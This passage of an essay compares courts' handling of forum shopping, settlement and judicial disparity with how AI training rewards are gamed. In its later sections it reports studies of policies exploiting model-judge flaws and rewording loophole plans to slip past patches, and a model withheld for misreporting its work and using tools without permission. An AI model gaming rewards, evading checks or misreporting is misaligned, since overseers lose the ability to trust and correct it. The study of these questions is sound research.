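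This complicates the contrast between adaptable courts and fixed rewards. A judge may decide a case with full hindsight, but the rules about who hears it are usually fixed before anyone files, and they are as open to exploitation as any reward function. The patent owners in Marshall followed every filing rule, though their disputes rarely had more to do with Marshall than with any other town.

### Attempts to take the choice away

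Random assignment is the obvious remedy, since it turns 0.8 back into 0.5. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted a policy of random assignment for civil suits that seek to block or compel state or federal government action. A court would draw the judge from the whole district, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). The Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* also suggested milder steps, such as sharing a single-judge division's cases with judges elsewhere in the district.

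But the policy is not binding. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports that the chief judge of the Southern District of Texas welcomed the guidance for making that clear. The Northern District declined to adopt the policy, according to ABA Journal's *'Venue Is Not a Continental Breakfast'*. By November 2024, after Republicans in Congress objected, judicial officials had signalled they would not pursue a binding rule. The Northern District was still assigning cases by division in September 2026. A Republican senator has since proposed a bill on judge shopping, but observers who spoke to Law360 for *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* doubted it would make much difference.

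The policy would not have covered patent disputes or bankruptcies. The Western District of Texas did try to spread out its patent cases, 77% of which were before a single judge, Alan Albright, in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reports that plaintiffs then left for another federal division in Texas. The Eastern District received 1,245 new patent suits in 2025, nearly double the number two years earlier, according to the law firm Finnegan. So random assignment in one court does little if plaintiffs can easily file in another.

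Another approach is to make the choice of judge less valuable. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. According to a summary on Mondaq, the majority listed forum shopping among the problems these injunctions cause.

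Suppose blocking a policy in one state is worth 1 to that state's government, and blocking it in all fifty is worth 50. Raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 × 50 = 15 to the expected value if the judge can block the policy nationwide, but only 0.3 if the order protects a single state.

Universal injunctions also weaken random assignment, because the government's opponents need to win only one case. If three groups sue separately and each has a 50% chance of winning before a randomly assigned judge, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

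Some routes to a nationwide order remain after *CASA*. The justices did not decide whether courts may still vacate, or cancel, a regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs federal agencies. Lower courts have long done so, and Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* notes that this has the same practical effect as a universal injunction. The overtime rule that Texas defeated was such a regulation. Class actions can also reach the whole country.

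Sohoni (2026) thinks these alternatives make the decision's effect hard to estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions before the ruling, in roughly the first five months of Trump's second term. Some commentators expected such suits to return in another form. Picking the judge is therefore probably still worth about as much as before in challenges to regulations. *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA (2026)* proposes that a national panel choose the court at random in such cases, so that plaintiffs couldn't move to a friendlier district.

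### Choosing which disputes reach judgment

A court can interpret a statute only in the cases that people bring and don't settle. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) explains how some parties use this to their advantage. It distinguishes "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car crash, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company that handles thousands of similar claims. The injured person wants as much money as possible from one case. The insurer also cares about the rule the case might establish, so it can settle cases likely to set a precedent against it and fight those likely to set one in its favor.

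Suppose an injured person claims 100, both sides think the claim has a 60% chance of succeeding, and a trial would cost each of them 15. The injured person expects 60 − 15 = 45 from a trial and should accept any offer above that. An ordinary defendant expects to lose 60 + 15 = 75 and should pay up to that amount to settle. But if the defendant is an insurer and losing would also set a precedent that costs it another 100 in later cases, it should pay up to (0.6 × 200) + 15 = 135.

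At that price the insurer can offer 110, which is more than the whole claim. Someone who will never sue again has no reason to refuse, so no court rules on the question. If this happens often enough, published decisions will favour repeat players even when every judge is impartial.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained which disputes go to trial when both sides have the same amount at stake. With the same costs, a trial happens only if the least the plaintiff will accept is more than the most the defendant will pay. If *P* is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *D* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, that means

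100*P* − 15 > 100*D* + 15, or *P* − *D* > 0.3.

For a case to go to trial, the two sides have to disagree by more than 30 percentage points about the plaintiff's chance of winning. They seldom disagree that much about an easy case, so easy cases settle and courts mostly try close ones. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that are tried, whatever the legal standard is.

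The result changes when the stakes are unequal. If the defendant stands to lose 200, a trial requires 100*P* − 15 > 200*D* + 15. Even if the plaintiff is certain of winning, the case goes to trial only if the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance below 35%. Such a defendant goes to trial only when it expects to win, so it wins most of its trials.

The model gives a reason not to judge a court by its win rates. Patent owners won 72% of jury trials in the Eastern District of Texas and 61% nationwide. The gap may not measure the district's bias, because if everyone knows a court is friendly to plaintiffs, defendants will settle more of the cases there for higher sums, and the effect may barely appear in the trials. Neither figure is close to 50%, so the simplest version of the model doesn't fit patent cases well.

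The household robot's training had no close equivalent to this kind of selection. The camera scored every run, and the robot could not keep a bad one from being scored, whereas courts see a sample of disputes that the parties have already filtered.

But the parties make mistakes. Liberty Global took a weak case to an appeals court, and other companies' advisers now have to account for the precedent. Both sides also have to agree to settle. An advocacy group that sues to establish a rule is a repeat player too, and it may turn down any amount of money.

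### Shaping the record and the argument

Judges learn most of the facts from the parties, so companies can shape the evidence for the economic substance doctrine's test of purpose. Nobody raised Belgian law when Liberty Global's board approved Project Soy, but the next company can make sure that somebody mentions a non-tax reason and that the minutes record it. Some companies will think harder about their business reasons, but others will only write better minutes. The test can then end up checking only the paperwork, much as the robot's camera checked only whether the floor was clear.

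The main protection is an opponent with a reason to challenge the evidence, which makes minutes harder to fake convincingly. The government's lawyers, for example, could question Liberty Global's representative under oath and get an answer that did not suit the company.

Two recent cases before Chief Judge O'Connor had no such opponent. On 4 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Texas over a state law that let some immigrants pay the lower tuition reserved for residents. Texas agreed the same day that the law was invalid, and O'Connor permanently blocked it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Texas*, the two sides had evidently planned the case to get rid of the law. Outside groups have asked an appeals court to undo the judgment. Bloomberg Government's *Texas, DOJ Duck Collusion Claim in Migrant Tuition Program's End* (2026) reports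 that lawyers for the two governments did not directly address the claim of collusion at a hearing a year later.

On 22 June 2026 the roles were reversed, and Texas sued the Justice Department over a 2024 regulation that let immigration judges pause deportation cases without deciding them. The department immediately agreed to abandon the regulation, and O'Connor declared it unlawful the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. United States Department of Justice*, three cities and a legal aid group asked in August to join the case and defend the regulation, but O'Connor refused and they appealed. The Supreme Court has since declined to block the settlement, according to The Texas Tribune's *Courts*.

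Court-approved settlements are common and often sensible, and O'Connor may have been right about both laws. But an agency that wants to withdraw a regulation must normally let the public comment first, a step the Treasury skipped in Liberty Global's case. Here a friendly lawsuit took one day, and nobody in court argued for the other side. In both cases the parties had also filed in a district where they could choose the judge with some confidence, which made gaming through a friendly lawsuit easier.

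### Changing who judges

The last method, replacing the adjudicator, is the legal counterpart of reward tampering.

In states that elect their judges, someone with a pending case can try to do this directly. A West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million in damages. Before the appeal, the company's chief executive spent $3 million to help a challenger defeat a sitting justice of the state's highest court. The challenger won and later voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the award. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the new justice should have stepped aside because the risk of bias was too great.

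Federal judges are harder to replace, because the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them and they serve for life. But enough appointments can change a court. McNeil (2026) reports in *Trump is stacking the Southern District of Texas with judges* that Trump's appointees will soon be a majority of the active judges on that court, which handles some of the largest numbers of immigration prosecutions in the country. Three of the five judges he has appointed there in his second term are former prosecutors who helped carry out his immigration policy. The Senate confirmed another, an aide to the governor of Texas, 50 to 47, according to Law360's *Senate Confirms Abbott Aide To Texas Federal Bench*.

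I would not put presidential appointments in the same category as *Caperton*. The Constitution gives presidents the power to appoint judges, presidents of both parties choose people who share their views, and the votes are public. An appointment also affects thousands of future cases, so it is a clumsy way to win any particular one. But a government is the largest repeat player, and it chooses many of the judges who will hear its cases.

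### How far appeal and published reasons help

An appeals court can remove much of the advantage of getting a friendly trial judge. Appeals judges decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge, and most loophole cases depend on a question of law. If Liberty Global had won before a sympathetic judge in Denver, the government would have appealed, and the same Tenth Circuit majority would presumably have ruled against the company.

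A panel also evens out differences between individual judges. If the three judges in the example sat together and voted independently, the party would win a majority 50% of the time, the same as before one judge drawn at random, and no party could choose a friendly judge.

Appeal is much weaker protection against the methods used in east Texas. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's procedural decisions only for an abuse of discretion, and they ignore errors that did not affect the result. A defendant who is refused summary judgment also usually cannot appeal until the trial is over. Most defendants settle long before then, so Klerman and Reilly conclude that these practices were almost completely shielded from review. They add that the leeway in a standard makes it easier for a judge who wants to attract plaintiffs to favour them.

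Parties can also seek out a favorable appeals court. A taxpayer who disputes a bill without paying it goes to the Tax Court, while one who pays first can sue for a refund in a federal district court, as Liberty Global did. Appeals from both courts usually go to the appeals court for the taxpayer's region, but appeals from a third, the Court of Federal Claims, go to a different one. Large companies can compare the appeals courts' precedents before deciding where to sue.

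Published reasons let appeals judges, scholars and later parties check whether a ruling follows from the law. They help most when a court has heard both sides and has to answer the loser's arguments. A settlement leaves no reasons, and an agreed judgment may leave very few. Reasons also help people game the next case, because a lawyer who has read everything a judge has written knows which arguments that judge likes.

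### AI agents as users of courts

Reading everything a judge has written takes a lawyer weeks, and few clients can pay for it. AI agents may make it cheap. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents to become "consumers of law", using contracts and courts to pursue their goals. He imagines a start-up whose founder leaves most of the work to a team of agents. One agent buys market data, the supplier fails to deliver, and the agent sues for a refund.

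An AI agent cannot currently do this in its own name, because AI agents have no legal personhood and no standing (the right to bring a case). Kolt points out that an agent might get around this by hiring a person to act for it, and that several online platforms already let agents hire people.

Kolt mainly describes ordinary disputes, not attempts to game the courts, and he writes about a possible future rather than measured behaviour. But each of the four methods depends partly on information that agents are good at gathering. An agent could compare the records of every judge in every division before filing. It could also estimate which of a client's thousand disputes would set the worst precedents, and settle those first.

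This could help one-shotters as well as the companies they face. An injured person with a capable agent might know as much about the judge as the insurer does. But the agent would not give that person any reason to care about precedent. An insurer's offer of 110 for a claim of 100 would still be a good deal, and an agent loyal to its client would recommend taking it.

Kolt worries more about agents that help make the law they are subject to, such as one that drafts lenient rules for cryptocurrency and then trades under them. He sees an early sign of this in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which lists several of those models among its authors. Some US federal judges already use AI tools to research cases and draft opinions, and Kolt expects most legal agents to run on a small number of underlying models. If so, a party's agent and a judge's assistant may sometimes be copies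 of the same model, and the agent could test its arguments on itself before filing them.

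## The view that training rewards are less fixed than the contrast assumes

On the fifth view, training is closer to adjudication than the contrast with a fixed reward suggests. The household robot's designer wrote its reward formula once and never changed it, and almost any court looks adaptable by comparison. Developers rarely train modern language models this way. They revise rewards that go wrong, and they often have another model read and grade each answer.

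The similarity between training rewards and court-interpreted law depends on which parts of the reward stay fixed while a policy trains on it, and on what a developer can undo afterwards.

### Three kinds of reward

The simplest reward is a hand-written rule. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers rewarded accurate answers and following a required format. The rule stays the same throughout a training run, but the developer can rewrite it between runs.

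Nobody knows how to write a formula for a quality such as helpfulness. Developers who want it ask people to compare pairs of answers, and then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives every answer a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

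chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Developers then usually freeze the reward model and train the policy on its scores. Between runs, they can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Wu notes that developers can reuse a reward model across tasks, which saves money but can let one flaw affect all of them.

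The third option is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, often against a written rubric. Some developers use a longer set of principles, which the AI company Anthropic calls a constitution. The judge and its instructions normally stay the same during a training run. Between runs, a developer can change a sentence of the rubric in an afternoon, without recruiting anyone to compare answers.

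The table checks each kind of reward against a court's powers to examine unforeseen facts, consider purpose, take back a gain and give reasons.

| | Hand-written rule | Reward model | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually frozen during a run | The rule | The trained scoring model | The judge and its rubric |
| Open to change between runs | The rule | The comparisons, and the model trained on them | The rubric, or the judge itself |
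| Unforeseen facts | No | Only if they resemble something in the comparisons | Yes, if the judge can see them |
| Purpose | No | As far as people's choices reflected it | Yes, if the rubric explains it |
| Taking back a gain | No | No | No |
| Reasons | No | No | Often, though training may use only the score |

A model judge is the most like a court. If it were told that the owner wanted a tidy house and given a log of everything the robot did, it could lower the score for an item hidden under the sofa, even if nobody had anticipated that case. In Kaplow's terms, the developer has replaced a rule with a standard. But if the judge receives only the photograph of the floor, the robot can get a high score by hiding items as easily as it did with the formula.

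A policy also gets far more chances with a frozen judge than a litigant gets in court. Liberty Global argued for its tax deduction before one trial judge and one appeals panel. A policy may submit tens of thousands of answers to the same model judge in a single run, and the judge gets no harder to fool during that run.

### Which flaws in a model judge a policy exploits

Some model judges accept answers to maths problems even when the answers contain no mathematics. A developer who tests a judge before training may find a dozen such flaws and want to know which ones a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested a way to predict this.

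Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates, and call the result the trick's exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

In the experiments, the policy produced 256 responses per step. A trick that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about 6.1 rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses would earn about 0.7. The first trick is the greater danger, even though the judge catches it more often, because it appears in far more responses.

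The policy was a small language model working on maths problems with whole-number answers. On its own, it used the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples containing 14 kinds of trick. They varied how common each trick was independently of how well it fooled the judge. They then did 36 training runs with seven judges. The judge's verdict was the only reward, while a separate checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether the answers were right.

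The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the trick with the highest exposure was the first whose use rose sharply. The trick that fooled the judge most often was first in 6 of those runs, and the most common trick was first in 2. The researchers also recorded predictions before six further runs with only two tricks each, and all of them were correct.

A judge's overall accuracy gave little protection against being exploited. One judge was right 97.9% of the time on ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Other researchers had built that judge from a model that was right only 93.3% of the time, and the policy exploited that model in one of three runs. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with two of the most common tricks.

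All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same problem, so a reward counts for more when the others fail. The researchers calculated that an accepted trick was worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

They also repeated four of the runs with a rule that blocked one trick. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick that had become common first, another trick replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps in a 300-step run. Their forecast of the next trick was right in three of the four runs.

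These results come from one small model, and the researchers had planted the tricks. A more capable policy might find tricks that nobody thought to test. The tested policy had to produce a trick by chance before training could reinforce it, so a glaring flaw in the training judge could go unused. Flaws would probably be exploited differently in a courtroom, where lawyers study a judge's past rulings for weaknesses to target.

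### SocioHack and patches that bind only later schemes

Legislatures, too, usually close loopholes one at a time. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues simulated that process to see whether a language model trained on a reward would find gaps in regulations without being told to look for them.

SocioHack, a test by Liu and colleagues, has 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds.

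In each setting, the policy reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of patches, then writes a plan. A second, frozen language model translates the plan into actions, works out the consequences and scores the outcome. In a setting about airline tickets, for example, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving.

The reward depends on the score but is not the score itself. A plan that breaks a patch, or that the system cannot parse, gets zero. Any other plan gets a base of 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus a number between 0 and 1 for its rank among the valid plans in its batch. Training then strengthens whatever led to rewards above the batch's average.

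Suppose the best score so far is 300, a batch has four plans, and the ranks of the three valid plans convert to 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Plan | Score | Breaks a patch? | Reward | Compared with the average of 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | Yes | 0 | −0.875 |
| B | 350 | No | 1 + 1 = 2 | +1.125 |
| C | 280 | No | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | +0.125 |
| D | 200 | No | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.375 |

Plan A would have been the most profitable, but an earlier patch covers it. Plan B earns the highest reward whether it is an honest bargain or a new loophole, because the reward calculation does not include the regulation's purpose. After each round, the system writes a patch for every successful exploit and adds it to the list that the policy reads next.

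Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of historical loopholes that the policy found, and precision, the share of its strategies that matched a historical loophole. They compared training with three search methods that left the model unchanged.

| Method, on the 32 historical settings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the reward | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Sampling many plans at once from the untrained model | 53.75% | 84.34% |
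| Evolving better prompts for the untrained model | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Prompting the untrained model repeatedly with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

One airline plan matched nine of the ten loopholes that airlines had closed in reality. The plan was to buy "hidden city" tickets, which means booking a cheap flight to a distant city and getting off at the connection. Travelers would carry only hand luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the final stop, and keep their frequent flyer accounts off these bookings.

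The model found 53.75% without any training, which is most of the 61.25%. It may have read about many of these loopholes, because Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. Training also did no better than the best alternative on the planted loopholes. It found about 52% of them in both the realistic and the invented settings, while evolving the prompts found 52% in the realistic settings and plain sampling found 61% in the invented ones. SocioHack is therefore good evidence that a model asked only to score well will propose loopholes, but weaker evidence that training makes it much better at finding them.

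The patches did not stop the policy from searching for loopholes. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical settings. In the drug patent setting, the policy found 64 different loopholes while the system accumulated 58 patches. Many of the later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to satisfy the patches. The patches still had some effect, as scores in most of the settings peaked early and then fell, and the pass rate in the last round was zero in four of the five.

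Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by as much as 20. The policy took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the historical ones. The penalties applied to events such as an airline or a platform suspending an account, so a plan that avoided those events was not penalized for defeating the regulation's purpose.

SocioHack's patches work like legislation because they bind only later strategies. Once a plan earns its reward, training uses that reward to change the policy. The simulation has no court that can judge the plan against the regulation's purpose and take the score back.

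The real history of drug patents included a court that interpreted the law after the fact. Under US law, a brand-name drug maker that sues a generic rival over a patent can get an automatic 30-month delay in the rival's approval. Some companies got several delays in a row, until Congress passed a statute in 2003 limiting them to one. Companies also settled patent suits by paying rivals to stay off the market for a time. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that competition law could apply to such payments, in a case about a deal the companies had already made. The trained policy exploited these two gaps in the same order that Congress and the Court addressed them, then exploited others that Congress has discussed but not closed. SocioHack treats both the statute and the ruling as patches that apply to future conduct.

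A developer could add a reviewer to do the court's job, but it would have to be a good one. When Liu and colleagues prompted the policy to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average. If a reviewer with that success rate cancelled the gain whenever it caught a scheme, a scheme that gained 100 when missed would still gain 63 on average. To bring that average down to zero, the reviewer would also have to impose a penalty of more than 170 each time it caught the scheme.

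### Taking back a gain after the policy has changed

A reward only strengthens the robot's tendency to do whatever earned it, so the closest equivalent to disgorgement would be to reverse that change.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In the household example, a developer who found the clutter at the end of training could restore a checkpoint from the middle, when the robot was still putting six items in their proper place. This would remove the bad habit, along with everything else the robot had learned since. Disgorgement is more precise, because it takes only the net profit. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't change the reward, so further training would teach the robot the same habit again. The developer would have to correct the reward and then pay for another training run.

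Neither remedy deters in the way a court's remedy can. Liberty Global's advisers knew in 2018 that a judge might later reject Project Soy, and could take that risk into account. Training adjusts a policy using the rewards it receives during the run, so deleting the policy a month later cannot change what it learned. A language model might have learned from its training text that developers withdraw models that misbehave, but that could lead it to hide misbehaviour as easily as to avoid it.

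A developer can also keep a finished model from the public. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

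After training, OpenAI compared what the model did with what people want from such a model, much as a court compares a scheme with a statute's purpose. It also gave its reasons publicly. But withholding a model does not change the tendencies it acquired in training, and OpenAI, rather than the model, loses whatever a more capable product would have earned. OpenAI acted more like a regulator refusing to license a drug than a court ordering a wrongdoer to repay a profit. It is also unclear whether a flawed reward was the cause, since a model can become less honest for other reasons.

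OpenAI was also judging its own product, whereas courts normally disqualify a judge who has a stake in the case. In November 2026 it invited in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that are starting to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring independently. Their evaluations give the company a more neutral opinion, but unlike a court order, an evaluation cannot by itself compel a developer to withdraw a model.

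### Training as a kind of adjudication

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging and training have the same structure, and he thinks AI researchers have been rediscovering what lawyers already know. A judge looks for patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new case, and a language model does something similar with its training data. Sometimes several extensions fit the past decisions or the data equally well, and the judge or the model needs another way to choose.

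Caputo compares two training methods with two theories of how judges should decide cases. One method is Anthropic's constitutional AI. People write a set of principles, and a model uses them to choose between pairs of answers. A reward model learns from those choices, and the policy then trains on its scores. Anthropic's 2023 constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Caputo pairs this method with the theory of Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who thought that when the written law doesn't settle a case, judges should look for a decision that fits past cases and rests on sound moral principles.

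The other method starts from cases. Researchers at the University of Washington proposed collecting examples that experts had evaluated and using them to guide a model in new situations. Caputo connects this method to the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describes judges as reasoning by analogy from cases whose outcomes people already accept. People can often agree on an outcome without agreeing on why. One person might think a chatbot should refuse to help a burglar because theft is wrong, and another because the company could be sued, but both would accept the refusal as a precedent.

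Caputo thinks that rules and examples depend on each other. A rule like Hart's ban on vehicles in the park gets its meaning from examples. But a list of examples does not show which similarities matter, and Sunstein later accepted that analogies depend on principles. Caputo therefore suggests having AI systems draft rules with examples of how the rules apply, so that people can respond to both.

The comparison fits the moment when a person or a model chooses between two answers better than it fits the rest of a court's job. A judge hears from two opposing sides, the loser can appeal, and the ruling can change how the next judge decides. In an ordinary training run, nobody argues against the policy's answer, and a frozen reward model's earlier scores don't affect how it scores the next answer.

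Caputo recognises that using one model to oversee another is risky because the developer then has to align both. He also thinks a single model should apply a principle more predictably than a crowd of annotators who get tired and understand words differently, though it may miss meanings that some of those people would have noticed. A single judge would also make forum shopping pointless. But Lyu and colleagues' runs show that a policy that finds a flaw in that judge can exploit it everywhere, with no second judge to catch the mistake.

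Anthropic has since moved its written guidance closer to the way courts explain themselves. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially dangerous situations. For example, the constitution says that when Claude's aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

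That explanation can guide a model in situations no one imagined when the rule was written. For example, the rule alone may leave unclear whether it still applies when the model is very confident that its overseers are wrong. The explanation suggests that it does, because a model with flawed values could be just as confident. Lawyers similarly use the reasons in a court's opinion to apply a ruling to situations the court did not foresee.

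Still, a court writes its reasons after hearing a real dispute, while Anthropic writes its constitution before the model acts. Anthropic can revise the text for the next model based on how the last one behaved, but that change happens between training runs. During a run, something has to score whether an answer respects the constitution's reasons. If a frozen model does the scoring, the model being trained can learn to satisfy that judge instead of respecting the reasons.

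## How much a decision depends on which judge hears the case

Litigants can game the courts by choosing a judge only to the extent that judges disagree. Liberty Global would have lost wherever it sued if almost every federal judge would have rejected Project Soy, but if half of them would have allowed it, the company's tax bill depended largely on which judge it happened to get.

Comparing judges' records is a poor way to measure how much a decision depends on the judge. One judge may give longer prison sentences than another because she is stricter or because her cases involve worse crimes. Judges also rarely decide the same case separately, so their decisions can rarely be compared directly.

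### How random assignment separates the judge from the case

Many courts assign cases to their judges at random. Over a few hundred cases, each judge in a courthouse should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims, serious and minor crimes, and good and bad lawyers. If the judges' results differ by more than luck would explain, the judges themselves are the likely cause. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when they randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo.

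The more cases judges decide, the less luck can explain differences in their grant rates. If a court grants 40% of applications on average and a judge decides 100 of them, the standard error of that judge's rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Nearly all judges who apply the same standard should therefore have rates between 30% and 50%. A judge with a rate of 5% or 88% is almost certainly applying a different standard.

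The difference between two judges' grant rates also gives the minimum share of cases they would decide differently. If one judge would grant 88 of a given 100 applications and another would grant 5, they would disagree on at least 83. Judges with equal rates may still disagree, because two judges who each grant 50 of the 100 might choose the same 50 or entirely different ones.

Courts don't always assign cases strictly at random. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a 2021 report by a data research centre at Syracuse University, notes that judges who have officially retired but still take some cases may play specialised roles. Even perfectly random assignment cannot show which of two judges is right.

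### Asylum

The largest differences between judges are in US immigration courts. Asylum applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution at home for a reason such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between 2000 and 2004. Because the strength of claims varies by country, the study also compared judges in the same court on applicants of a single nationality.

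| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate | Least share of cases the two would decide differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% | 83% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% | 91% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% | 81% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% | 72% |

The last column is calculated as above, assuming that the two judges had similar cases. These are the extreme judges in each court, but large differences were common. For applicants from the countries that produce many successful claims, 32% of the judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York had overall grant rates more than one and a half times their own court's average or less than half of it.

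Some of the difference between judges correlated with publicly known traits. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%, and the gap remained when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues controlled for other factors, including the judges' earlier careers.

Even in asylum cases, decision-makers can be quite consistent with one another. Government officers interview many applicants before any court hears their cases. In one regional office, these officers granted 72% of Ethiopian claims on average, and no officer's rate was less than half that average. In another, officers' grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 88%.

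Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong, since a generous judge may be deciding fairly while harsher colleagues lower the average. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who wrote a response to the study, thought some inconsistency may have to be accepted, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

The gaps between judges have lasted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) compared judges' grant rates over the six years to August 2025. Rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. But a court's consistency can change quickly. In 2021, TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* gave Sacramento as an example of a court where the choice of judge might matter less. Four years later, Sacramento had the fourth-widest gap in the country,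 at 84.2 percentage points.

Grant rates have since fallen across the whole system. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted only 5.5% of asylum claims in June 2026. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and have no life tenure, and 279 were fired or resigned over two fiscal years that began with 735 judges in post. New appointments explain only part of the fall. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the beginning, by an average of 33 percentage points.

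When the average grant rate is as low as 5.5%, judges have little room to differ, because those who grant at least half of the claims they hear can account for no more than 11% of the cases. Gaps between judges may therefore shrink in the next few years even if no one decides cases more accurately.

Judges would probably differ less over a tax scheme than they do over asylum claims. An asylum judge often has to decide whether to believe a frightened person with few documents, and Frank thought nobody could predict how a judge would answer that kind of question. In *Liberty Global*, by contrast, the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts.

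### Criminal sentences

Sentencing offers a rare chance to see what happens when judges gain discretion. In the 1970s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and researchers found that a defendant who got three years from one judge might have got twenty from another. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which judges had to follow in most cases. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005) and gave judges more freedom to depart from them in *Kimbrough* and *Gall* (both 2007).

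Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. She found that a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, or harsher than about five in six colleagues, gave sentences 2.6 months longer than an average judge did before *Booker*, and 5.3 months longer after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*.

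Yang attributes part of the disparity to prosecutors' use of mandatory minimum sentences as well as to judges' discretion. Earlier research also suggests that discretion increases disparity. When the guidelines first took effect, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% to 11% in 25 cities, according to a study by Anderson, Kling and Stith that Yang cites.

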